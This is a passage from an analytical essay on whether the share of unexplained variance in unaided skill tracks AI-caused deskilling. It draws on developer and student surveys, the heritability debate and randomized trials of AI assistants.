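A defender of the measure could reply that people who all use AI do not use it equally. A program could record hours of use, or the fraction of work that people hand over, instead of a yes or no. Call this amount x. If each additional unit of x changes unaided skill by b, then

U = σ² / [b² × variance of x + σ²]

The earlier formula is a special case in which x is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, so its variance is p(1 − p). If x instead measures how much each person uses AI, U can stay below 1 even when everyone uses it, as long as some people use it more than others.

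Programmers currently differ in how much they use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 31% of daily users spend four or more hours a day with AI tools, 24% spend two to four hours and 26% spend one to two. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) groups developers by how they produced their code in the previous month. Agents wrote on average 84% of the code produced by "agentic coders" (about 31% of developers), 40% for "AI-assisted coders" (47%) and 10% for "manual coders" (23%).

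For a rough calculation from these figures, let x be the fraction of a developer's code that agents write, and treat everyone in a group as having that group's average. Then x has a mean of about 0.47 and a variance of about 0.075. Suppose unaided skill falls in proportion to x and the average developer has lost 0.45σ, as in the earlier example with 90% users. U is now 0.934 instead of 0.978, so the graded record accounts for three times as much of the variance. Differences within each group would lower U a little further, but the developers estimated their own percentages, and random errors in those estimates would make the relationship look weaker.

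So the reply works for programmers as they are now, if the loss is proportional to x, but it stops working if their habits converge. Suppose that in a few years agents write 100%, 90% and 80% of the code in the three groups, and that each unit of x still causes the same loss of skill. The average loss would almost double, to 0.88σ, while the variance of x would drop to about 0.005 and U would rise to 0.995. Pearce makes the same point about smoking, which explains much of the variation in lung cancer when people smoke anything from nothing to several packs a day, but very little when almost everyone smokes one pack.

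It is hard to predict how soon programmers will converge. JetBrains found that one in five already writes no code without AI help. But it also found that 32% to 35% of programmers in China, Japan and South Korea generate more than 80% of their code with agents, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. Differences this large would keep a graded measure informative for some time.

The share can also fail without convergence, because the loss may level off at a low level of use. If developers stop practising debugging as soon as agents write a tenth of their code, and lose 0.5σ as a result, then all three groups have lost the same amount and x explains none of the differences between them. The amount of use may also be the wrong thing to record, as the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues suggested. If the loss depended on something else, such as how long people try a problem before asking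 for help, U could be close to 1 even in a profession where hours of use varied widely.

### Losses that reach non-users

So far, people who avoid AI have kept all their skill. But they work and study alongside people who use it, and may lose skill because of what those people do. Economists call such effects on bystanders *spillovers*.

Suppose the spread of AI costs everyone an amount s of unaided skill, whether they use it or not, and costs users a further amount d. The gap between the groups is only d, so

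U = σ² / [p(1 − p)d² + σ²]

fall in population mean = s + pd

The shared loss s lowers the mean but does not appear in U. Suppose half the population uses AI and each user has lost 0.5σ in total. If non-users have lost nothing, U is 0.941 and the mean has fallen by 0.25σ, as before. If non-users have lost 0.3σ, the gap shrinks to 0.2σ, U rises to 0.990 and the mean has fallen by 0.4σ. If non-users have also lost 0.5σ, U is 1 and the mean has fallen by 0.5σ. Recording hours of use doesn't reveal the shared loss, because it is the same however many hours a person uses AI.

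Spillovers can happen through teaching. Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students* reports that 65% of the UK undergraduates surveyed said assessments had changed significantly in response to AI. Students who never use AI generally have to take the same assessments as their classmates. If a university replaces essays with projects that assume AI help, these students may get less practice in building an argument alone. Both groups may get more practice if supervised exams replace the essays instead. A spillover can be a gain as well as a loss, and U would not measure either.

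AI may also weaken the skills of people who don't use it, by changing what they learn from their mentors. A resident who works without AI still learns by watching supervisors reason through a case, and will see less of this if the supervisors let AI do the first reading. In the AMA's survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills in current medical students and residents, while 28% had the same concern about themselves. These are worries, not measurements of skill loss. Something similar could happen in software. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers generate more than 80% of their code with agents, a larger fraction than among juniors, so a junior who writes code by hand may have a mentor who rarely does.

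Non-users also depend on knowledge that other people share. In Stack Overflow's survey, 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions, though 16% visit more to check the sources of AI answers. If fewer visits also mean fewer posted questions and answers, a programmer who avoids AI will find less help there. Respondents named coworkers more often than any other source of specific answers (72%). If those coworkers lose their skill at working without AI, their answers may get worse for everyone who asks.

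None of these surveys tested whether non-users have become less skilled, so s is unknown and could be close to zero. It is also likely to change as AI spreads. If one person in a department of 20 uses AI, the other 19 still practise the skill and can teach it, but if 19 use AI, the remaining person has nobody to learn from. Comparing that person with the other 19 would miss the loss they all share. Comparing the department with its own past, or with departments where few people use AI, could reveal it, though those departments may differ in other ways.

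## What heritability research teaches about variance shares

Geneticists have argued for more than fifty years about heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences. It has the same structure as the statistic proposed for AI, with heritability corresponding to R² and the remaining variance to U. The argument is mostly about what one can conclude from such a share, and many of the mistakes geneticists have identified are easy to repeat with AI.

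### A ratio that changes when the genes do not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* starts from a simple equation, in which V_P is the variance of the trait, V_G is the part due to genetic differences and V_E is the part due to differences in environment:

V_P = V_G + V_E

heritability = V_G / V_P

Suppose that for height in some country V_G is 25 and V_E is 75. Heritability is then 25 / 100, or 25%. If a food program gives all children a similar diet and V_E drops to 25, heritability rises to 25 / 50, or 50%. People's genes and the effect of those genes on height haven't changed. Heritability rose only because environmental differences now cause less of the variation in height.

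The same thing can happen to U. Suppose half of a company's programmers use AI heavily, and as a result each of them finds 2 fewer faults on the fault-finding test. The gap contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 to the variance. If scores within each group have a variance of 16, R² is 1/17 and U is 0.94. The company then gives everyone the same training. The gap stays at 2 faults, but the programmers become more alike in other respects, and the variance within each group drops to 4. R² rises to 1/5 and U falls to 0.8. A manager who looked only at U would wrongly think AI had become far more damaging.

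Geneticists usually cannot observe V_G, so they infer it from relatives. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Let A be the share of the variance due to genes whose effects simply add up, and C the share due to surroundings that twins have in common. The correlation between twins, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers, is then

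identical twins: r_MZ = A + C

fraternal twins: r_DZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ). In the encyclopedia's example, height has a correlation of 0.95 in identical twins and 0.55 in fraternal twins, so its heritability is 0.8. The formula assumes that C is the same for both kinds of twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the formula counts any resulting extra similarity as genetic.

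### Life span with and without accidents

Twin studies have typically put the heritability of human life span at 20% to 25%. *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%* (Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures understate how much genes affect aging. Most of the studies used people born in the 18th and 19th centuries, when accidents and infections killed many more people than they do now. If one identical twin drowns at 25 and the other dies of heart disease at 85, their life spans look unrelated even if both were aging at the same rate.

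The records of these historical twins lack causes of death, so Shenhar and colleagues could not simply leave out the drownings. They used a model instead:

risk of death at age t = m_ex + f(t, θ)

Here m_ex is the risk from "extrinsic" causes such as accidents and infections, which is the same for everyone at every age in the model. The function f gives the risk from the body's own decline, and θ stands for inherited characteristics that make this risk differ between people.

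The researchers first fitted the model to historical death rates. They then simulated pairs of twins, giving identical twins the same θ and fraternal twins values correlated at 0.5. They adjusted how much θ varied between people until the simulated identical twins were as similar in life span as the real ones. Finally, they reduced m_ex to zero, kept everything else the same and recalculated heritability. They did this with two versions of the model.

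| Twins | Pairs | Heritability in the records | Heritability without extrinsic deaths (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, born 1870–1900 | 2,872 | 0.23 | 0.57 and 0.47 |
| Swedish, born 1886–1925 | 9,880 | 0.35 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| Swedish Adoption/Twin Study of Aging, born 1900–1935 | 1,042 | 0.33 | 0.53 and 0.47 |

Their overall estimate is 0.55. The adoption study, which includes twins who grew up apart, also provides a check that doesn't involve removing any deaths. Between its earliest and latest birth cohorts, extrinsic mortality fell to about a third of its earlier level and heritability roughly doubled. Cohorts born a few decades apart have much the same mix of genes, so this is a real-world version of the food program example.

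In *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, the blogger dynomight argues that the new 50% figure describes an imaginary world in which nobody dies in accidents, and objects to treating these real deaths as an error to correct. At something like today's extrinsic mortality, about 0.001 per year, dynomight estimates from the paper's own curves that heritability is 35% to 45%.

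In Science Media Centre Spain's *Human life expectancy is more hereditary than previously thought* (2026), the demographer Tim Riffe points out that "extrinsic" refers to a constant background risk in the model. Demographers normally use the word for deaths from external or behavioral causes, which depend strongly on age and social conditions. But when Shenhar and colleagues let extrinsic risk rise with age, the estimates stayed within 1% of the originals.

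A more technical objection is that vulnerability to infections or accidents may run in families. The model leaves this out, so it counts the resulting similarity between twins as an effect of the genes for aging. According to simulations in *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability*, the omission could make the estimate about 9 percentage points too high, or 3 to 19 points too high under other plausible assumptions.

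Despite these objections, 23% and 55% can both be correct, because they measure different things. U is ambiguous in the same way, since analysts could calculate it from raw scores, or first remove the variance due to bad luck on the day of the test, or also remove the variance due to education. If AI use is unrelated to luck and education, each step leaves the gap between users and non-users unchanged and lowers U. Anyone who publishes U would therefore need to state which other differences between people it includes.

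### Lewontin's argument

In *Rethinking the heritability of aging* (2026), a commentary published in Science with the life span study, Bakula and Scheibye-Knudsen welcome the higher estimate. They say that if genetics largely fixes life span, there is limited scope for influencing the rate of aging, particularly through lifestyle. Inferring such limits from a heritability of 55% is the kind of reasoning that the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked in 1974.

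In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin calls it a fallacy to treat heritability as a measure of how well an intervention would work. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely when the environment changes. For example, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that damages the brains of children on an ordinary diet. If all children ate that diet, genes would explain which children had the damage, but a special diet from birth largely prevents it.

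Lewontin's argument starts with a single case. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. Genes and environment are like the second pair, since a plant without either has no height.

Geneticists get around this by asking about differences between individuals instead. They write an individual's distance from the population mean as a sum:

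Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's score and m is the population mean. G is the average score of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE is the *interaction*, which is how much higher or lower people with particular genes score in a particular environment than expected from the two averages. The last term, e, is everything else.

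The trouble is that G and E are averages over the population that the researchers happened to study. G depends on which environments people with those genes live in, and E depends on which genes are common in that environment. Lewontin therefore calls the analysis "local". To find out what would happen elsewhere, one needs the *norm of reaction*, a table or graph of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Suppose this is the norm of reaction for two varieties of a plant:

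| | Cold field | Warm field |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| Variety B | 10 cm | 20 cm |

A farmer grows equal numbers of both varieties in each field. If all the plants are in the cold field, variety accounts for every difference in height and heritability is 100%. If half the plants are in each field, both varieties average 15 cm and heritability is 0. If 90% are in the cold field, A averages 19 cm, B averages 11 cm, and heritability is 64%. The table is the same in all three cases, and only the proportion of plants the farmer puts in each field changes.

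Real organisms can behave like this. Lewontin cites an experiment that measured how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Some chromosomes led to poor survival at every temperature, but most led to relatively good survival at one temperature and relatively poor survival at another.

Lewontin allowed one exception. An analysis of variance can reveal how genes and environment act if their effects add up, meaning that the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment. But a study that covers a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate the interaction between genotype and environment, so finding little interaction there doesn't justify assuming that the effects add up everywhere. Lewontin concluded that geneticists should "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

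### When AI harms only novices

Prior skill could matter to the effect of AI as temperature matters to the plants. Suppose that heavy AI use stops novice programmers from learning to find faults and causes them to lose what they had learned, while experts keep their skill. Their average unaided scores on the test of 20 faults might be as follows:

| | Little AI use | Heavy AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 4 |
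| Experts | 14 | 14 |

This is a norm of reaction for AI use. Suppose also that half the novices and half the experts use AI heavily, and that individual scores vary around each of the four averages with a variance of 4. U then depends on whom the company employs:

| Workforce | Variance associated with AI use | Total variance | R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novices | 0.09 | 9.31 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
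| 50% novices | 2.25 | 20.75 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 90% novices | 7.29 | 16.51 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In all three companies, a novice who uses AI heavily finds 6 fewer faults. The first company would conclude from its U that AI hardly matters, which is nearly true of its current staff but badly wrong for the trainees it hires next year. In the second company, heavy users score 3 points lower than the others on average, but no individual has lost 3 points, because the novices among them have lost 6 and the experts none.

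The second company also illustrates Lewontin's point that removing a source of variation can increase the total. AI use accounts for 11% of the variance, but the effect of equalizing it depends on the level of use everyone ends up at. If everyone becomes a heavy user, novices average 4 and experts 14, and the total variance rises by 40%, from 20.75 to 29. If nobody had ever used AI heavily, novices would average 10 and the variance would be 8, which is 61% lower than it is now.

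Analysts also have to decide where to count the interaction, which adds another 2.25 to the variance in the second company. A calculation that only compares users with non-users leaves it in U, even though it exists because of AI. Counting it in AI's share instead doubles R² to 0.22 and lowers U from 0.89 to 0.78.

Interaction can hide AI's effect completely. Suppose heavy AI use makes novices catch 3 fewer faults, while experts catch 3 more because reviewing AI drafts is good practice. With equal numbers of each, users and non-users have the same average and U is 1. Reporting novices and experts separately would reveal both effects.

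The numbers are invented, and the real pattern could be the opposite. Bainbridge expected experienced operators to lose their skills once machines took over, and beginners have less skill to lose. If AI harms experts more, a profession with many experts would have the lower U. If AI reduces the number of faults each person catches by the same amount, which is Lewontin's exception, the gap measured at one company is a fair guide to the gap at another. Their values of U can still differ.

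### Rising test scores and high heritability

Lewontin was replying in part to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who in 1969 put the heritability of IQ at about 0.8 and argued that this pointed to a genetic explanation for racial differences in school achievement. One of Lewontin's replies was a thought experiment about corn. Two plots are sown with the same mixture of seeds, and conditions are uniform within each plot but better in one than in the other. The differences in height within each plot are then entirely genetic, even though the difference in average height between the plots is entirely environmental.

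Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, show mathematically that this holds in general. Even perfect knowledge of heritability within two groups provides no information about why their averages differ. One can define a heritability for the difference itself, but it behaves strangely. If genes shift one group's average by δ_G relative to the other's and environment shifts it by δ_E, then

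between-group heritability = δ_G² / (δ_G + δ_E)²

To apply the same formula to AI, we would replace δ_G with AI's effect. Suppose this year's reviewers find 1 fault fewer on average than reviewers did five years ago. AI may have lowered the average by 3 while better training raised it by 2, which gives (−3)² / (−1)² = 9. The formula also gives 9 if AI raised the average by 3 while worse training lowered it by 4. A share can't be greater than 1, and the result doesn't show whether AI did harm or good.

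Successive generations are groups too, and the differences in their IQ scores posed a puzzle. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that found average gains of about three IQ points per decade over the past century, although scores have recently declined in several countries. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. William Dickens and Flynn, in an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria, reported that each generation outscored the last by 9 to 20 points in one nation after another. The change was far too fast to be genetic, yet kinship studies had found that IQ was highly heritable, which seemed to mean that environment had little effect on it.

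The conflict looks severe. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 225. If heritability is 0.8, differences in environment account for the remaining 20 percent, or 45, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A gain of 20 points is about three times that. The average person today would therefore need a better environment than all but about 1 in 700 people in the previous generation had. Dickens and Flynn describe the requirement as the top tenth of one percent.

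One possible solution is that the change reaches everyone, so it moves the mean without adding variance, like a cause shared by a whole population in Rose's argument. But many of the likely causes, such as schooling, also vary within a generation. Dickens and Flynn, in *Heritability estimates versus large environmental effects* (2001), offer a different solution, in which people's environments come to match their abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with their basketball example. Tall, athletic children are more likely to get coaching and a place on a team, which makes them better still. Identical twins who grow up apart may both get these advantages, and a twin study then counts the benefits of coaching as genetic.

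Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of IQ leads a person to get enough extra books and encouragement to add another two-thirds of a point. Those gains bring more encouragement in turn, so a 1-point advantage eventually grows to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 points. The total is the same whether the first point came directly from the person's genes or from a good school.

If the direct genetic advantages have a variance of 20 and the boosts from outside a variance of 5, tripling both multiplies their variances by 9, to 180 and 45. Heritability is again 180 / 225 = 0.8. But environment now accounts for much more variance than 45, because it supplies 2 of the 3 points that follow from each genetic point and all 3 that follow from each outside point. Its variance is 4 × 20 + 9 × 5 = 125, and its standard deviation is 11.2 points. A 20-point gain is only 1.8 times that, so the average person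 today needs a better environment than about 26 in 27 people had before, which is a large but believable improvement.

Dickens and Flynn also propose a social multiplier, by which people become more able when those around them do, so a small environmental change could have an even larger effect. Dickens told Scientific American that heritability is of little use in thinking about the direct impact of genes on IQ. *To g or Not to g?* notes that psychologists still debate whether the gains reflect general ability at all, but the puzzle concerns the scores, whatever they measure.

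Likewise, AI could have lowered a profession's average ability by a lot even if AI use explains only 5% of the differences within the profession. A feedback loop could also mislead analysts about AI, as it misled readers of twin studies. A programmer who finds debugging slightly harder than colleagues do may hand more of it to AI, get less practice and then hand over even more. After a few years, the gap between this programmer and the others is much wider. Earlier ability predicts that gap well, so an analysis that attributes everything earlier ability predicts to earlier ability itself will count damage from AI as a difference in talent.

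### The case for heritability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability is misleading about the causes of human traits, but names several dissenters. Neven Sesardic defends heritability strongly and accuses its critics of hastily accepting weak arguments. Christopher Pearson and Omri Tal defend it more cautiously.

Part of their case is that Lewontin's preferred alternative is almost impossible to obtain for people. Nobody can raise the same human genotype in twenty environments and plot the results, and for most traits nobody knows which genes and environments to compare. Researchers also have to measure how important interaction is. If it is small for a given trait in a given population, heritability is a reasonable summary of the differences there.

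Breeders also use heritability successfully. If a farmer breeds only from plants that are 10 cm taller than average, and the heritability due to additive genetic effects is 0.4, the next generation should be about 4 cm taller than the last. Even Lewontin accepts using heritability to predict the response to selection, though he considers this only of academic interest for humans.

*Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* interprets high heritability differently, as a sign of fairness, on the grounds that when a country gives every child good food, health care and schooling, the remaining differences in intelligence are mainly genetic. Some studies have indeed found lower heritability in poor families, although others have not. But equally bad schools would also reduce differences in environment, so high heritability alone cannot show that a country's schools are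 good.

All these defenses are limited to a stated population under its existing conditions. U has a similarly modest use. If a hospital wants to know which of its radiologists need extra practice, U indicates how well it could choose them from their AI use alone. Knowing a radiologist's AI use shrinks the typical error in predicting their score to √U times what it would otherwise be. With a U of 0.94, the error shrinks by only 3%, and the hospital would do better to test everyone. With a U of 0.5, it shrinks by 29%, and heavy users would be a sensible group to test first if they are the ones who do worse.

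Such a prediction is only as good as the test. In *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (October 2026), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer discusses new heritability estimates for 14 traits from 500,000 pairs of siblings. He complains that the study measures personality with a single question about talking versus listening. The huge sample makes the estimate for that question precise, but it doesn't make the question a measure of personality. A U from a million programmers would have the same weakness if the test covered only spotting missing brackets.

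### How AI access differs from genes

The comparison with heritability is inexact in several ways, most of which help researchers studying AI. Schraiber and Edge recommend carefully controlling the environment as the best way to separate causes. Biologists do this in a "common garden", where they grow organisms from different places under the same conditions. Researchers cannot control people's genes or childhoods this way, but they can randomly assign who gets an AI assistant, as Wiles and colleagues did with the Boston consultants.

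Random assignment also lets a company estimate the norm of reaction, which human geneticists cannot do. The company could assign some novices and some experts to work with AI, assign others to work without it, and later test everyone unaided. The four averages would fill in the table of novices and experts with real numbers. They would describe the effect of that company's assistant over the length of the trial, and the company could use them to predict what would happen if it hired more trainees, which it could not do from any value of U.

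AI use is also easier to measure. Heritability estimates based on relatives can change drastically with the assumptions made about how families work. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018) recount in *Missing compared to what?* that Newton Morton's research group first estimated the heritability of IQ at 0.75. In 1982, with a somewhat larger collection of family data, the same group put it at 0.31 and attributed 0.42 to cultural inheritance. Researchers studying AI can see from software logs who used an assistant and for how long, so they don't have to infer it from how much colleagues resemble each other.

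Direct measurement, though, can miss part of an effect. Twin studies capture the combined effect of all genetic differences, including unidentified ones. By that method, the heritability of IQ is about 50%, but the genetic variants that the largest study had found by 2018 explained less than 5% of the variance. Geneticists call the gap between such figures "missing heritability". A U based on logged hours is more like the lower figure, because R² leaves out the effect of anything the log doesn't record, such as whether people try a problem before asking for help.

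Finally, the genetic makeup of a country hardly changes in a generation, so a heritability estimate goes out of date mainly because the environment changes. An estimate of AI's share also goes out of date because AI use changes within months, as the surveys of American schoolchildren showed, and because the assistants keep changing. This also limits what random assignment can achieve. A trial that followed programmers for five years, long enough to observe a slow loss of skill, would end with assistants very different from those it began with.

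## Randomized experiments and the variance shares they imply

The randomized experiments completed so far lasted only minutes or weeks. Most give some people an AI assistant, take it away, and then compare them with people who worked without it. Because chance decides who gets the assistant, the comparison can show what effect it had. Converting the results into values of U also shows how that measure would describe effects whose size and direction are already known.

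### Test results once the assistant is gone

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of checking AI. The researchers asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A random half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills the researchers considered most important for overseeing AI-written code.

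The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic's summary both give 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned by fixing them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

These programmers were learning something new, so the result is about never-skilling, not the loss of a skill they already had. They also took the quiz right after the tasks. Although they did not test it, the researchers expect AI agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because people who use agents don't have to think about what to ask.

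*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without aids. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes, while others also had either "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or "GPT Tutor", a version designed to protect learning. Compared with students who had only books and notes, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam.

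An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the figures behind these percentages. The comparison group averaged 0.321 on the exam, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT Base group scored 0.054 lower after adjustment for previous grades, teacher and a few other factors. An unadjusted comparison of the averages, which the researchers had planned in advance, gives a smaller gap of 0.035.

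GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it on the practice problems, so its users had plenty of mistakes to catch. Students did worse on the practice problems that it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but there was no clear sign that this reasoning carried over to the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying answers without absorbing the reasoning, good or bad. The students did not realize that they had learned less.

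The three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* come closer to testing a skill that people already had. In total, 1,222 American adults worked on fractions in two experiments and on reading comprehension in the third. After 10 to 15 minutes, everyone got three final problems to solve without AI. In the first fraction experiment, people who had just lost the assistant solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The figures were 71% and 77% in the second fraction experiment, and 76% and 89% in the reading experiment.

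The first of these gaps is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three with the assistant's help. This excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

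Part of each gap comes from giving up. The AI group skipped more problems in all three experiments, though not significantly more in the second, and skipped problems counted as wrong. But even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of each gap. How long the effect lasts is unknown, because the researchers tested people immediately after removing the assistant.

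The four-week study in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* tested a skill that matters directly for oversight, telling real news from fabricated news. In three sessions, 67 participants judged pairs of headlines and images, and a chatbot then tried to argue them out of any wrong judgments. This raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Between week 0 and week 4, their accuracy just after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points, nearly all because they mistook fabricated items for real ones. Their accuracy measured at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7).

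The study had no comparison group, so tiredness or boredom could have caused the decline. Each person judged only four new items at a time, and 28 of the original 105 participants dropped out.

### When AI did no harm

GPT Tutor did not have the same effect as GPT Base. Its prompt included the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer. Students who used it scored 127% higher in practice than the comparison group. On the exam they scored 0.004 lower, a difference that Bastani and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The exam therefore showed no learning gain either, although the students believed they had done better on it.

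People who had an unrestricted assistant but used it for hints also did well. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. Among the programmers, the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the average without AI. The four who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39%.

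These contrasts are weaker evidence than the main results because people chose how to use the assistant. In the fraction experiment, the remaining 12% of the AI group, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89% of the final problems. The comparison group had also worked without AI and solved only 77%. So the subgroups probably differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on an easy test at the start were similar.

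In one trial, using AI to learn improved students' later performance without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly chose which of 211 undergraduates could use AI while learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and writing an essay on it. On a test without AI right afterwards, students in the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent less time writing and more reading and searching for information. More students in the AI group than in the other group broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

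Guidance on how to use AI may matter more than access to it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, studied an econometrics course in Chile in which every student could use a specially built AI assistant. Emails that encouraged a random third of the students to use it did not improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, a random half received emails on how to use it as a tutor and verify its answers, and they did 0.21 standard deviations better on the exam than the other half.

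Time pressure might explain why some trials found harm and another found a benefit. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes asked students to study as they would for a college assignment and paid them according to their performance. But neither trial varied its instructions, and the two trials also differed in subject, participants and test.

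### Converting an average difference into R² and U

To compare results from different tests, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' means by the standard deviation within the groups. The result is the standardized difference, or d:

d = (mean of AI group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation within groups

In the first fraction experiment, the mean was 0.57 for the AI group and 0.74 for the comparison group, and the standard deviation was about 0.38. So d is −0.17 / 0.38, or about −0.45, which means the AI group did almost half a standard deviation worse.

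This is the ratio Δ/σ from the formula for adoption, which becomes

R² = p(1 − p)d² / [p(1 − p)d² + 1]

where p is again the fraction of people who have used AI. If the groups are equal in size, p(1 − p) is 1/4, and multiplying the top and bottom by 4 gives

R² = d² / (d² + 4)

For d = −0.45, R² is 0.2025 / 4.2025, or 0.048, and U is 0.952. If 90% of people had used AI, p(1 − p) would be 0.09 and the formula would be R² = d² / (d² + 11.1).

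The next table applies both formulas to the randomized trials. It treats the groups as equal in size, which is roughly true. The d for the school exam is the adjusted difference divided by the comparison group's standard deviation of 0.277. The last column assumes that AI would have the same effect on each person if 90% of people used it.

| Unaided test | AI group compared with the others | d | R² | U | U if 90% had used AI |
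|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming quiz | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | −0.74 | 0.120 | 0.880 | 0.953 |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% solved, not 74% | −0.45 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.982 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% solved, not 89% | −0.42 | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% solved, not 77% | −0.20 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| School exam, GPT Base | 5.4 points lower out of 100 | −0.19 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
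| School exam, GPT Tutor | 0.4 points lower out of 100 | −0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Undergraduates' knowledge test | 6.7 points higher out of 100 | +0.27 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

Even the largest harm here leaves 88% of the variance unexplained. In the last column, every U is closer to 1 or was already 1, although more people would have been affected. The misinformation study has no row because all its participants used the chatbot.

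Small trials give very uncertain shares. With 26 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the programmers' d runs from −0.18 to −1.30, so U could be anywhere from 0.99 to 0.70. An earlier pilot with 20 programmers found a d of −1.7, or a U of 0.58. Shen and Tamkin expected the pilot to exaggerate the effect and planned the main trial around an effect half that size.

The second fraction experiment shows how much a more detailed record of AI use can lower U. Whether someone had the assistant accounts for only 1% of the variance. Splitting the AI group into people who asked for answers, people who asked for hints and people who did not use the assistant raises the share to 4% and lowers U from 0.99 to 0.96. Part of that increase reflects how people sorted themselves into these subgroups rather than the assistant's effect on them.

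### Gains and losses with the same U

Because the formula squares d, a loss and a gain of the same size have the same U. For example, access to the assistant lowered results in the second fraction experiment by 0.20 standard deviations, which gives a U of 0.990. In the Chilean trial, the guidance that Gallegos tested raised exam results by 0.21 standard deviations, which gives a U of 0.989. That trial compared students with and without guidance, rather than with and without AI, but the arithmetic is the same.

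A benefit can even have a lower U than a harm. U is 0.982 for the undergraduates who learned more with AI and 0.991 for the school students who learned less with GPT Base. A regulator who read a low U as a warning would therefore investigate the college before the school.

The problem grows when an analyst combines results from several places. Suppose AI raises unaided scores by 0.2 standard deviations at half of a country's schools and lowers them by 0.2 at the other half. The average d is zero because the positive and negative effects cancel out, but the average R² is 0.01 because R² is 0.01 at every school.

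Even if AI has no effect, chance differences between randomly assigned groups will put R² a little above zero, whichever group scores higher. In a trial with n people in two groups and no effect, R² averages 1 / (n − 1), at least when scores follow a bell curve. For 52 people this is about 0.02. A trial of that size with a harmless assistant would have a typical U of 0.98, which is lower than the U from the second fraction experiment, where the harm was real. Statisticians can correct for this on average, but the correction makes some estimates of R² negative and some values of U greater than 1.

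The difference between the groups' means shows both the direction and the size of the effect. A monitoring program could publish the direction next to U, but it would have to compare the means to find the direction, and that comparison would already give the size.

### Large effects that explain little variance

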